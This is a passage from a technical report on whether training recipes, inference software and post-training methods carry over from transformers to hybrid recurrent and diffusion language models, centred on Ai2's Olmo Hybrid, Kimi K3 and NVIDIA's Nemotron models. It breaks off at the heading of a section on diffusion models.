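| Setting | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (parallel copies of the operation in each layer) | 32 | 30 |
| Width of the network | 4,096 | 3,840 |
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Learning-rate schedule | Hand-built in pieces | Smooth decay to 10 percent of the peak |
| Pretraining mixture | Mixture for the 7B model | Improved mixture from Olmo 3 32B |
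| Midtraining batch size | Standard | Doubled |
| Position signals for long texts | Stretched to cover longer texts | Removed |

The first three changes were needed to make the comparison fair. Gated DeltaNet uses more parameters than attention, so with 32 heads the hybrid had 7.7 billion parameters and trained more slowly than Olmo 3. With 30 heads it trained slightly faster than Olmo 3, at 8,200 tokens per second per GPU compared with 8,000. The new schedule, mixture and batch size reflected what Ai2 had learned since Olmo 3, so they would probably have suited another transformer too.

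Only the last change clearly depended on the architecture. Attention needs an added signal that marks each token's position in the text, but a recurrent layer processes tokens in order and can track position without one. On a test of finding information in 64,000 tokens of text, the hybrid scored 85.0 without the signals and 76.9 with stretched signals, while Olmo 3 scored 70.9.

With this lightly edited recipe, *Olmo Hybrid* needed 35 percent fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same error on held-out Common Crawl text, and 49 percent fewer to match it on MMLU. After pretraining it was behind Olmo 3 on code and general questions, but after midtraining it led in all five areas of Ai2's test suite.

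The better mixture and the new schedule could explain part of the gain, but Ai2 had started an earlier run on the old mixture and seen similar trends. It also ran a separate study in which only the architecture varied.

### The architecture search

Ai2 compared 14 architectures at seven sizes, from a nominal 60 million to 1 billion parameters, using the same data and optimizer settings for all. One was the transformer. The others differed in the type of recurrent layer, the share of attention layers (from none to half), their placement and two details inside Gated DeltaNet. The table shows average bits per byte on mathematics, code and question answering for five of the designs (lower is better). Both hybrids in the table have three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

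| Architecture | 60M | 370M | 760M | 1B | Actual parameters at "1B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 | 1.28 billion |
| Mamba2 only | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 | 1.42 billion |
| Mamba2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 | 1.39 billion |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 | 1.55 billion |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 | 1.48 billion |

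The Mamba2 hybrid beat the transformer at each of the first six sizes but lost at the seventh, 0.698 to 0.682. A team that had compared only those two designs and stopped at 760 million parameters would have wrongly switched to the hybrid. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the transformer at 1 billion, but its lead had shrunk from 0.078 to 0.013, and it had 16 percent more parameters. These scores alone would not have been a strong reason to train it at 7 billion.

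The finer choices mattered less. Spreading the attention layers evenly through the network was slightly better than grouping them in the middle. Four variants of the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, covering two forms of the update rule, each with and without an output gate, ended within 0.004 of each other at the largest size. A team adapting a recipe can therefore use its compute to test a few large choices, above all the type of recurrent layer.

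### From small runs to a forecast

To predict results at larger sizes, Ai2 fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

to the transformer, the pure Gated DeltaNet model and the hybrid. L is the average error on held-out text, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A / N^α is the penalty for having too few parameters, and B / D^β is the penalty for training on too little data. Each model yielded five data points, because Ai2 paused the run at five token counts, briefly lowered the learning rate to zero to get a finished model, and then resumed.

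When Ai2 fitted all five constants, the estimates were too uncertain to compare, so it set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and fitted only E, A and B. The hybrid's data coefficient B was 83.7 (95 percent interval 80.2 to 87.1) and the transformer's was 94.9 (88.7 to 102.0). Because the exponent is small, the transformer needs (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8 times as many tokens to reach the same data penalty. In the actual 7-billion-parameter runs, it needed about 1.5 times as many to match the hybrid's error on Common Crawl.

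The fitted formulas predicted the final error of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3 percent, although no model in the study had more than about 1.5 billion parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the prediction was off by 1.7 percent, more than the gap between the two architectures at 7 billion. The method was therefore accurate enough to choose between the architectures at 7 billion but might not be at 32 billion. Ai2's projection that a 70-billion-parameter hybrid would need 1.9 times fewer tokens has a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 5.8, so the hybrid might need more.

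### What the search cost

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Ai2 trained every small model on up to eight times the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount of data, a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter from a 2022 DeepMind study. At that maximum of 160 tokens per parameter, a run takes about 6 × N × 160N = 960N² operations, or 2.1 × 10²¹ for the largest Gated DeltaNet hybrid, which has 1.48 billion parameters.

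The search's 98 runs took about 5.2 × 10²² operations in total, based on actual parameter counts. The final pretraining run took 2.6 × 10²³, so the search used about 20 percent as much compute. If Ai2 set the number of tokens by nominal instead of actual model size, the figure is about 15 percent. At 8,200 tokens per second, the final run used around 200,000 GPU-hours, or $400,000 at $2 per hour. The search would then have cost $60,000 to $80,000, if the small models used the chips as efficiently. The 14 largest models account for more than half of the search cost.

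A team in a hurry could use much less compute. Ai2 picked Gated DeltaNet and the three-to-one ratio from early experiments, each of which trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and took about 0.2 percent of the final run's compute. Ai2 did the 98 runs later to repeat those experiments under controlled conditions.

In other ways the 20 percent is too low. Other researchers had spent years developing Gated DeltaNet, and Ai2 took the layer and its initialization from an open-source library. An entirely new layer would have neither the years of research nor the existing code. Ai2 also gave every architecture the same optimizer settings, which descended from a transformer, and this may have disadvantaged designs that work better with different settings. Trying seven learning rates in all 98 cases would have taken at least as much compute as the final run. With μP, the shortcut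 that Seo and colleagues tested, a team could instead try seven learning rates on the smallest hybrid, using about 0.01 percent of the final run's compute, and carry the best one over to larger models.

### Problems that small runs miss

Small runs predict average error well but are bad at predicting whether training will stay stable. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had no special trouble training versions of its Mamba hybrid with up to 1.3 billion parameters. *Jamba* (2024) reports that at the full size of 52 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, the error repeatedly jumped because some values inside the Mamba layers had grown very large. Adding one normalization step inside those layers solved the problem, but the team could discover the need for it only by starting a very large run.

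Reports conflict on how well transformer training settings suit recurrent layers. In the original *Mamba* (2023) experiments on DNA sequences, the best learning rate was four times the transformer's, though the models had at most a few million parameters. NVIDIA's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) found in small tests that similar settings worked best for Mamba and transformers, so the company used one set for all its 8-billion-parameter models. The Technology Innovation Institute had more trouble training a 7-billion-parameter model without attention. According to *Falcon Mamba* (2024), the error jumped at random, higher learning rates made the jumps worse, and Mamba was more sensitive to the learning rate than transformers are.

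Olmo Hybrid trained more stably than Olmo 3, its transformer counterpart. Ai2 counted how often the size of the gradient jumped at least six standard deviations from its recent average. The jumps became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained but stayed rare in the hybrid. The difference may come from the type of recurrent layer, the remaining attention layers or two more years of experience. Olmo Hybrid shows that replacing layers can go smoothly, but Jamba shows that a team should plan for at least one surprise at full size.

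### Diffusion models needed new scaling laws

A diffusion model's designers must decide how to corrupt the text, how much noise to use at each point in training and how heavily to weight errors at each noise level, and no transformer recipe contains those settings.

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the best training settings for diffusion language models, using 21,345 training runs for one part of the study. The formulas that set the batch size and learning rate of autoregressive models also worked for diffusion models, but the best split of compute between parameters and tokens was different. With the same compute, a diffusion model did best with 2 to 5 times as much text as an autoregressive one, and correspondingly fewer parameters. They also found that replacing tokens with a blank mask worked better than replacing them with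 random tokens.

Ni and colleagues' results suggest that developers wasted compute when they had to guess how to divide it between model size and training data. LLaDA, a large diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, was trained from scratch in 2025 on 2.3 trillion tokens. Ni and colleagues calculate that the same compute would have been better used to train a model with 15 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens.

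But von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion two months later. They found that diffusion models do best with more parameters and less text than autoregressive models, and that masks and random tokens perform about equally well at scale. They distrusted an earlier scaling study because it used one learning rate and batch size for every model and assumed that unlimited compute would bring the error to zero. So they tuned initialization and learning rates afresh on models with 25 and 50 million parameters, and found that normalization and bias parameters needed a learning rate 50 times lower than the main weight matrices. They then used a variant of μP to transfer the settings to larger models. This worked well, although the best batch size still depended on the number of training tokens.

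Von Rütte and colleagues checked their predictions by training a model of 10 billion parameters, which took 10²² operations, about 4 percent of Olmo Hybrid's pretraining compute. So neither study settles how to divide the compute budget of a frontier-scale diffusion model. When an architecture changes how text is generated, the optimizer settings need only re-tuning, but developers have to work out the rest of the recipe again, and two careful groups can reach different answers. Google avoided much of this work by converting a finished transformer into DiffusionGemma. That model uses random tokens as noise, the kind that did worse in Ni and colleagues' tests.

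### Learners without backpropagation

Everything above relies on backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients by passing the error backward from the output through every layer. AdamW adjusts parameters using those gradients, and μP keeps the adjustments in proportion. Some researchers want to replace backpropagation, partly because brains do not seem to learn that way. Their systems could not adopt either tool unchanged. In Seo and colleagues' tests, just switching the optimizer to Muon stopped the learning rate from transferring, even with backpropagation still in place.

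The evidence on such learners comes mostly from small experiments. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which gives each layer its own goal so that no error signal has to travel backward through the network. On small problems such as recognizing handwritten digits, it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalize quite as well. It is hard to tell from those results which settings would suit a model with billions of parameters.

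Developers of a new kind of learner could still train small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate, because this method does not depend on backpropagation. It works only if the system improves smoothly with size. If a new learner's abilities appeared only at large scale, or its best settings shifted unpredictably as it grew, the developers would have to search with large runs. Each trial might then cost as much as Ai2's entire search or more, and spare compute would largely determine how many trials they could run at once.

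## How much of the software that runs models fast is tied to attention?

Even with good training text and a good training recipe, a new architecture can be slow and expensive to use if its software is immature. Every neural network relies on matrix multiplication, so a new architecture can reuse the existing kernels for it. But the software built around attention took years to develop, and a different kind of layer can't use much of it. Hybrid models show how long it takes to build replacements when the new layer suits GPUs.

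### Why the same arithmetic can run at very different speeds

A GPU has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and fetching them often takes longer. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second but can read only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its main memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 billion bytes at 16 bits per parameter. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read all 14 billion bytes, which takes about 4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, roughly 14 billion operations, would take about 0.014 milliseconds. Engineers call such work memory-bound, because a faster processor would hardly help. Reading a long prompt is compute-bound, because the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it loads the parameters.

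A well-tuned kernel keeps data in the small, fast memory next to the processor. FlashAttention, now in its fourth version, does this by computing attention in tiles. Launching kernels also takes time, and a small kernel may finish before the computer can launch the next one. Engineers therefore fuse several operations into one kernel, which also keeps intermediate results out of main memory. They also record a sequence of launches as a compiled graph, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and replay it in one step.

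Software changes more than doubled the speed of Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Most of its layers are Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent type derived from Gated DeltaNet. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes the work on SGLang, an open-source inference engine. At first SGLang launched hundreds of tiny kernels for every token and generated 44 tokens per second for a single user. Engineers fused kernels, removed copying steps and combined calculations with the communication between GPUs, which raised the speed to 113 tokens per second after 15 rounds of changes. Faster communication accounted for 28 of the 68 tokens per second gained, because all the GPUs have to wait for it.

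Fast software can also depend on details unrelated to attention. K3 uses an unusual activation function, SiTU, in part of the network. According to a preview published before K3's release (vLLM, 2026), vLLM's fast kernel for 4-bit weights did not support SiTU, so engineers extended it to keep vLLM from falling back to a slower kernel.

### Which layers of software assume attention

| Software | What it does | How far it depends on attention |
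|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Carry out operations on a GPU | Matrix kernels suit any design, but attention kernels suit only attention |
| Compilers | Turn a model's code into fewer, larger kernels or a recorded graph | Little, though they may miss good ways to fuse a new layer's operations |
| Distributed training libraries | Split a model and its training data over many GPUs | Partly, because some methods of splitting work by attention head |
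| Inference engines | Group requests into batches, and store and reuse earlier results | Heavily, through the KV cache |

Even with compilers, engineers still optimize some kernels by hand. For an earlier Kimi model, vLLM relied on a compiler to fuse small kernels in the attention layers, but this slowed startup and left many kernels unfused. For K3, vLLM's engineers fused the kernels by hand.

To train Olmo Hybrid, Ai2 had to connect Flash Linear Attention, the open-source library that supplied the model's recurrent layer, to its own training software. Ai2 also added code that splits one long text across several GPUs. The hybrid trained slightly faster than Olmo 3, so training speed was not the main obstacle.

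Other teams had more trouble. In *Trouble in LA LA Land* (October 2025), Torsten Scholak, whose team was building hybrids, describes cryptic build errors and an afternoon spent looking for versions of three software packages that would run together without crashing. The team then found that the inference engine lacked features that were standard for attention models.

### How an engine reuses earlier work

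An inference engine handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and fills the KV cache. During decode, it processes one new token at a time and adds that token's key and value to the cache. For one layer and one request, the cache takes up

2 × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

With 32 heads of 128 numbers each, 32,768 tokens and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 512 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes).

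Prefix caching lets requests share this work. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a chatbot's standing instructions, and an agent usually resends its whole history at every turn. The engine divides the cache into blocks of tokens and hashes each block together with all the text before it. When a new request arrives, the engine hashes its prompt the same way, finds the longest run of matching blocks and processes only the rest. This works because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and earlier ones, so later text never changes them.

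Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The engine keeps the proposed tokens up to the first rejection, adds one token from the large model, and deletes the cache entries of the rejected tokens. For a single user, checking eight tokens takes little longer than generating one, so the speedup can be large. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the method raised K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second. The engine accepted about 4.7 tokens per step on code and 2.6 on creative writing.

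### Why a recurrent state breaks these methods

*Olmo Hybrid* reports that its recurrent layer, a Gated DeltaNet, needs 1.05 MiB at any text length, compared with 512 MiB for full attention at 32,768 tokens. The saving for the whole model is proportionally smaller. The attention layers that Ai2 replaced covered only the last 4,096 tokens, so by the formula above each needed at most 64 MiB, and the hybrid's remaining attention layers still keep their full caches.

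The recurrent state also has no separate entry for each token. Every new token overwrites it, and the engine can't undo the change, so reusing a prefix shared by two prompts requires a copy of the state from exactly the point where they diverge. K3's recurrent state takes about 54 MB per request, while its attention cache grows by about 27 KB per token. Saving the state at every token of a 100,000-token conversation would take 5.4 terabytes, compared with 2.7 gigabytes for the attention cache.

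Both engines save a few checkpoints instead. vLLM can save them at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens, and at the end of each prompt, because an agent's next turn usually starts by repeating that prompt. It can also save a checkpoint when the same prefix appears a second time. When a new request branches off from an earlier prompt, SGLang recomputes from the nearest earlier checkpoint and saves a new one near the branching point.

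vLLM also had to change how it matched prefixes. It stored recurrent states in blocks that covered several thousand tokens, and it could reuse a state only at the end of a block. Two requests might share nearly all of their prompt and still reuse nothing. The new design can find a match partway through a block and copies the saved state before a request extends it, so that the shared copy stays intact.

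Speculative decoding has a similar problem, because by the time the engine rejects a draft token, the state already includes it. The simple remedy is to copy the state after each draft token, which for eight tokens takes 512 KB per request, layer and head. SGLang instead keeps the last confirmed state and stores only the inputs needed to update it, which takes about a thirty-second of the memory. Once the engine knows how many tokens it will accept, it applies the updates for those tokens. An early version calculated one of the inputs with a slightly different formula, and LMSYS reports that the outputs looked correct while the state slowly drifted from its true value.

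Large services often run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs and must send the cache from one group to the other. vLLM's transfer software was written for layers that all use the same block format. *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM* (Lucchesi and Hu, 2026) explains that the engine now keeps two indexes to the same memory, one for attention blocks and one for recurrent states. In April 2026 this worked for Mamba2 but not yet for Gated DeltaNet, and hardly anyone had tested it with speculative decoding.

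### Diffusion needed fewer changes

Although diffusion changes how a model generates text, DiffusionGemma keeps its finished text in an ordinary KV cache. vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) reports that prefix caching worked without any changes.

Its engineers also reused the code for speculative decoding, treating the block of 256 tokens as a draft. While the model is improving the block, the engine counts all 256 tokens as rejected, so its position in the text does not move. When the block is finished, the engine accepts all the tokens at once. The request scheduler needed no changes.

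The attention kernels were written for batches in which every request attends only to earlier tokens. DiffusionGemma also attends to later tokens while it refines a block, and one batch can mix requests that do this with requests that don't. Engineers therefore changed two sets of attention kernels so that each request could have its own setting. With weights stored in 8 bits, vLLM then ran DiffusionGemma at 1,288 tokens per second for one user on an H200 GPU, about six times as fast as an ordinary autoregressive model and three times as fast as one that predicts several tokens at a time. The gain is greatest with one or a few users, when the GPU has spare capacity.

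A diffusion model with recurrent layers would probably need more new software. A recurrent layer processes tokens in one direction, so the developer would have to find a way to use later tokens in the block. Each pass over the block would also have to restart from a saved state.

### What went wrong with Olmo Hybrid

When Ai2 tested the hybrid in vLLM after post-training, scores fell sharply unless the team turned off compiled graphs and cascade attention, which speeds up requests with a shared beginning. Ai2 says compilation lowered scores because it changes the rounding slightly, and a recurrent layer carries every rounding error into its next update. Storing the state in 32 bits instead of 16 recovered similar scores with compilation turned back on, which supports that explanation.

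Turning off compiled graphs made the hybrid much slower. This matters most in RL, which depends on fast generation. The table gives the generation speeds Ai2 measured, in tokens per second, and in parentheses the thousands of GPU-hours it projected for generating 1.7 million attempts, with 1,024 running at a time. The March figures come from the first version of *Olmo Hybrid* and the April figures from a revision.

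| Tokens per attempt | Olmo 3 7B | Hybrid, compiled graphs on (March) | Hybrid, compiled graphs off (March) | Hybrid, compiled graphs off (April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 2,909 (0.3) | 3,483 (0.1) | 1,361 (0.2) | 1,410 (0.2) |
| 4K | 2,164 (2.7) | 3,023 (0.6) | 1,425 (1.4) | 1,565 (1.3) |
| 8K | 1,510 (9.1) | 2,247 (2.6) | 1,365 (4.3) | 1,592 (3.7) |
| 16K | 1,690 (18.2) | 1,486 (13.2) | 1,197 (16.0) | 1,495 (13.1) |
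| 32K | 1,247 (73.8) | 1,499 (41.9) | 654 (93.9) | 1,066 (58.9) |

In March 2026 Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the hybrid took more compute to train with RL than Olmo 3. Ai2's projections support this only for the longest attempts, at 32,000 tokens, where the hybrid needed 27 percent more GPU-hours. For shorter attempts, the hybrid was slower in the benchmark but took fewer GPU-hours, because its smaller cache let Ai2 fit the attempts on fewer GPUs. At 8,000 tokens, for example, the hybrid needed 24 GPUs and Olmo 3 needed 56.

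By April, better software had made the hybrid cheaper at 32,000 tokens as well. These are all projections of generation cost from a small benchmark, not results of complete RL runs. They show that immature software briefly erased much of the hybrid's expected advantage, and all of it at the longest length.

### Where the software stands now

In March 2026, Lambert estimated that better tools would take three to six months, which was about right. But engineers had started work on them well before then. vLLM (2025) first supported a Gated DeltaNet model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, in September 2025, using kernels from Flash Linear Attention. Better kernels and prefix caching for hybrid models were then still on the vLLM roadmap.

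The redesigned prefix caching arrived with K3 in July 2026 and also works for similar hybrids. In August, vLLM (2026) described a new Gated DeltaNet kernel for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips that ran 1.02 to 5.78 times as fast as the earlier one, depending on the model and the shape of the batch. A whole system speeds up less, because the kernel does only part of the computation. In one test, the kernel ran up to 5.9 times as fast, but prefill as a whole sped up by only 13 percent.

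The same post reports more than 25,000 tokens per second per GPU for Qwen3.5, a hybrid from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters. About eight in nine of those were prompt tokens. To reach this speed, the engine had to prepare each batch while the GPU was still working on the previous one. At first, timing errors in this process reduced accuracy to zero, but engineers fixed them. The final system stored the recurrent state in 16 bits, the setting that had caused trouble for Ai2, and still scored 88 percent on GSM8K, the same as a simpler setup. But GSM8K answers are short, so this does not rule out rounding problems over tens of thousands of tokens.

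According to the September release notes for vLLM *v0.29.0*, extra checkpoints during prefill shortened the wait for the first token by 9 to 25 percent in models with recurrent layers. The notes also list a fix for a timing error in copying the state. In November, vLLM announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another hybrid, on the day of its release. It also described RL on Kimi K3.1 in which the generation and training kernels match bit for bit, which addresses the kind of rounding mismatch that affected Ai2.

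Public software for layers like Gated DeltaNet took about 11 months to go from a first working version to prefix caching, split serving and fast kernels. K3 got the same features much faster because Moonshot had worked on the design with the engine's developers before release. Moonshot announced the model on July 16 and published the weights on July 27, which gave the engineers 11 days with a fixed version. These measurements cover Qwen3.5 and K3, so they don't directly show what RL on Olmo Hybrid would cost today. New models of any design also tend to get much faster after release. For example, vLLM raised the throughput of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fivefold within three weeks.

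### The hardware lottery

In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can succeed because it suits the chips and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker gave the example of neural networks. Researchers had the main algorithms by the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after 2012, when GPUs, originally built for video games, had made it practical to train large ones. Hooker also warned that as chips became more specialized, it would get more expensive to try ideas that didn't suit them.

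Hybrids seem to contradict the pessimistic version of this argument. When Moonshot announced its hybrid K3, Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight model available. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), it scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 series share a hybrid design, according to LMCache's *Qwen3.5 / Qwen3.6 / Qwen3.8 series*. Lambert guessed in March that there was about an even chance that one of the three leading closed models also used recurrent layers. Closed companies can write their own kernels, so delays in public software may affect them less than they affect a small team like Ai2's.

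But the history of recurrent networks also supports Hooker. Older recurrent networks had to process text one token at a time, which used GPUs inefficiently, and transformers displaced them. Recurrent layers became popular again, in today's hybrid models, only with a simpler update that a GPU can compute in parallel during training. Most of these hybrids also keep some attention layers.

They also had powerful backers. Moonshot published its own fast kernel for K3's recurrent layers, NVIDIA wrote others, and an independent programmer sped up Moonshot's version, which vLLM's engineers tested and adopted within a day. Few new designs would get this much help. MiniMax gave up on one efficient attention design partly because the supporting software was immature. Its later M3 model still needed its own kernel and cache work, according to vLLM (2026). Engineers also maintain software mainly for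 the models people use, and vLLM's September release removed ten older architectures. AI agents now help write kernels, which could make it easier to support an unpopular design.

Experience with the hybrids therefore applies best to designs that mostly do large matrix multiplications and share one fixed set of weights among all users. It applies less well to a system that keeps changing its weights for each user, or to one built around many small, irregular operations. Even with better kernels, the second kind of system might not run fast on today's GPUs.

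## Do preference tuning and reinforcement learning recipes work on other kinds of language model?

Even with fast software, a model with a new architecture needs post-training. The formulas for imitation, preference tuning and RL work unchanged on a hybrid model, though choosing the data and settings takes new experiments. A diffusion model can still learn by imitation, but the usual formulas for preference tuning and RL contain a quantity that it needs a lot of computation to calculate.

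### The formulas and what they assume

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a good answer y to a prompt x more likely. For an answer of T tokens, training minimizes

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}).

This is the pretraining objective, except that the sum covers only the tokens of the answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where answer A is better than answer B. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, give the loss as

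loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B)) ] ).

Here π(A) is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer A, and π_ref(A) is the probability under a copy of the model frozen before this step. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developer chooses. The loss falls when the model makes A more likely than the frozen copy does, or B less likely.

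Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, needs a grader instead of pairs. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the grader gives answer i a reward r_i. Training converts the rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and each correct answer earns one point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training adjusts the model to maximize the average over all tokens of

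min( ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ), with ρ = p_new(token | earlier text) / p_old(token | earlier text),

minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The ratio ρ measures how much more likely a token has become since the model wrote it, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the model gains nothing from making a token in a good answer more than 20 percent likelier in one round, so a lucky answer can't change it too much.

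DPO and GRPO therefore both need the probability that the model would produce a particular answer. A model that writes one token at a time calculates this by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the tokens. Because each token depends only on earlier ones, the model can compute all of these probabilities in one pass over the finished answer. This efficiency matters at scale. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes GRPO steps that each used 2,048 answers of up to 49,000 tokens, so one step could require 100 million token probabilities.

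A recurrent layer also uses only earlier tokens, so a hybrid model can compute the same probabilities in the same way, and all three formulas apply to it.

### The Olmo 3 recipe on a hybrid

Ai2 tested whether the contents of a recipe carry over too. It applied part of Olmo 3's post-training to *Olmo Hybrid*: SFT on long worked reasoning, then SFT on direct answers, then DPO. The data for direct answers and DPO was identical to Olmo 3's, but Ai2 added examples of the model calling outside tools to the reasoning data. It did not complete an RL run. Each table cell gives Olmo 3's score first, then the hybrid's.

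| Benchmark | What it tests | After reasoning SFT | After direct-answer SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 74.9 / 80.5 | 67.1 / 71.9 | 69.1 / 73.6 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 20.8 / 25.1 | 16.5 / 16.8 | 20.7 / 21.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 45.8 / 47.0 | 30.0 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 38.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 84.1 / 84.6 | 51.0 / 47.3 | 69.3 / 57.3 |
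| MATH | Competition mathematics | 94.4 / 93.8 | 65.1 / 66.7 | 79.6 / 72.9 |
| Omega | Harder mathematics | 37.8 / 35.1 | 14.4 / 16.0 | 22.8 / 19.5 |
| AIME 2025 | High-school mathematics contest | 57.6 / 55.2 | 7.2 / 8.8 | 20.4 / 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 | High-school mathematics contest | 69.6 / 66.2 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 23.5 / 10.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 67.8 / 65.5 | 20.0 / 21.3 | 18.8 / 22.0 |
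| AlpacaEval 3 | Quality of chat answers | 43.9 / 49.0 | 21.8 / 25.6 | 43.3 / 56.3 |

The hybrid kept its pretraining lead in knowledge through every step, but did worse at extended reasoning. After the reasoning SFT, it trailed Olmo 3 by 2 to 4 points on Omega, both AIME contests and LiveCodeBench. An AIME contest has only 30 problems, so a 3-point gap there is about one problem.

The two models differed more clearly during DPO. The direct-answer SFT had taught both to answer without reasoning at length, and their AIME scores had dropped to between 6 and 9. DPO on identical pairs then raised Olmo 3 to 20.4 and 23.5 on the two contests but left the hybrid near 10 on both. The preference data still changed the hybrid a great deal, raising its chat score by 31 points, compared with 21 for Olmo 3.

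Nathan Lambert, who led this work, guesses in Interconnects that the cause was a poor match between the hybrid and its teachers, the stronger models that generate much of the early post-training data. The best model overall is generally not the best teacher. Lambert suspects that different base models also need different teachers, and that the change of architecture made the hybrid different enough to need new ones. Ai2's earlier recipes had worked on one transformer after another with only small adjustments.

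Nobody has tested this guess directly. A team could do so by training Olmo 3 and the hybrid on data from several teachers and checking whether the best teacher differed between them. Ai2 also mentions simpler explanations unrelated to the teachers. Scores were sensitive to the settings of the inference software, and the hybrid had learned to handle long texts by a slightly different method.

### NVIDIA's hybrids show that the full pipeline can work

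NVIDIA has put hybrid models through every stage of post-training. Its Nemotron 3 Nano mixes attention with Mamba-2 layers and uses 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token. NVIDIA trained it with SFT on 18 million examples, then RL with automatically checked answers, then RL with rewards from a model that judges chat quality, and finally more RL with checked answers. The RL with checked answers used about 350,000 tasks, ranging from contest mathematics to simulated office work.

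Several of NVIDIA's findings concern training settings rather than formulas. Training on all tasks together gave steady gains, while training on one kind at a time often permanently damaged other abilities. NVIDIA removed tasks that the model already solved every time and moved gradually from easier to harder ones, because with random sampling the model learned mostly from the easy tasks. During RL on chat quality, the model's hidden reasoning kept getting longer, so NVIDIA added a bonus for shorter answers within each group, which cut the length by 30 percent without lowering accuracy.

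NVIDIA also corrected for small differences between the probabilities that the generation software and the training software compute for the same token. These differences distort the ratio ρ, and they could be larger in a recurrent model because rounding errors accumulate in its state.

The finished model performed about as well as transformers of similar size. On AIME 2025 without tools it scored 89.1, compared with 85.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 91.7 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It beat both on LiveCodeBench, with 68.3 against 66.0 and 61.0, and fell between them on MMLU-Pro. Unlike Ai2, NVIDIA did not train a matching transformer, so we can't tell from these scores how much the architecture helped or hurt, but they do show that a hybrid can learn extended reasoning with ordinary SFT and GRPO.

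The source of the training data is relevant to Lambert's guess. NVIDIA took much of its SFT data from DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Coder, all transformers, so a hybrid can learn to reason from transformer teachers. But NVIDIA had already built two generations of hybrids, and it decided how much of each dataset to use by measuring how much the model needed for each task, whereas Ai2 reused a mixture tuned for a transformer. Together, the two results most likely mean that transformer-written data works for hybrids, but that developers have to choose and balance it again.

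Even two hybrids from the same family needed different recipes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that a single round of SFT made a 120-billion-parameter model much worse at giving short answers to long inputs, because training averaged the loss over tokens. If a batch contains one answer of 10,000 tokens and one of 100, the long answer gets 99 percent of the weight. NVIDIA kept this average for a first round, which built reasoning skill, and then ran a second round in which every conversation counted equally. It also used a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth of the rate used for Nemotron 3 Nano.

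In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA extended the pipeline. After SFT and RL, it again distilled several specialists into one model, this time for video reasoning, the use of visual tools, and alignment. That model scored 51.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software. It beat the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra while using about 4.6 times fewer parameters per token. The smaller Lightning model had only one round of SFT and one kind of RL. So post-training needs re-tuning when layers are replaced, and a team that re-tunes it can get strong results on long agent tasks.

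### Why diffusion models lose the probability

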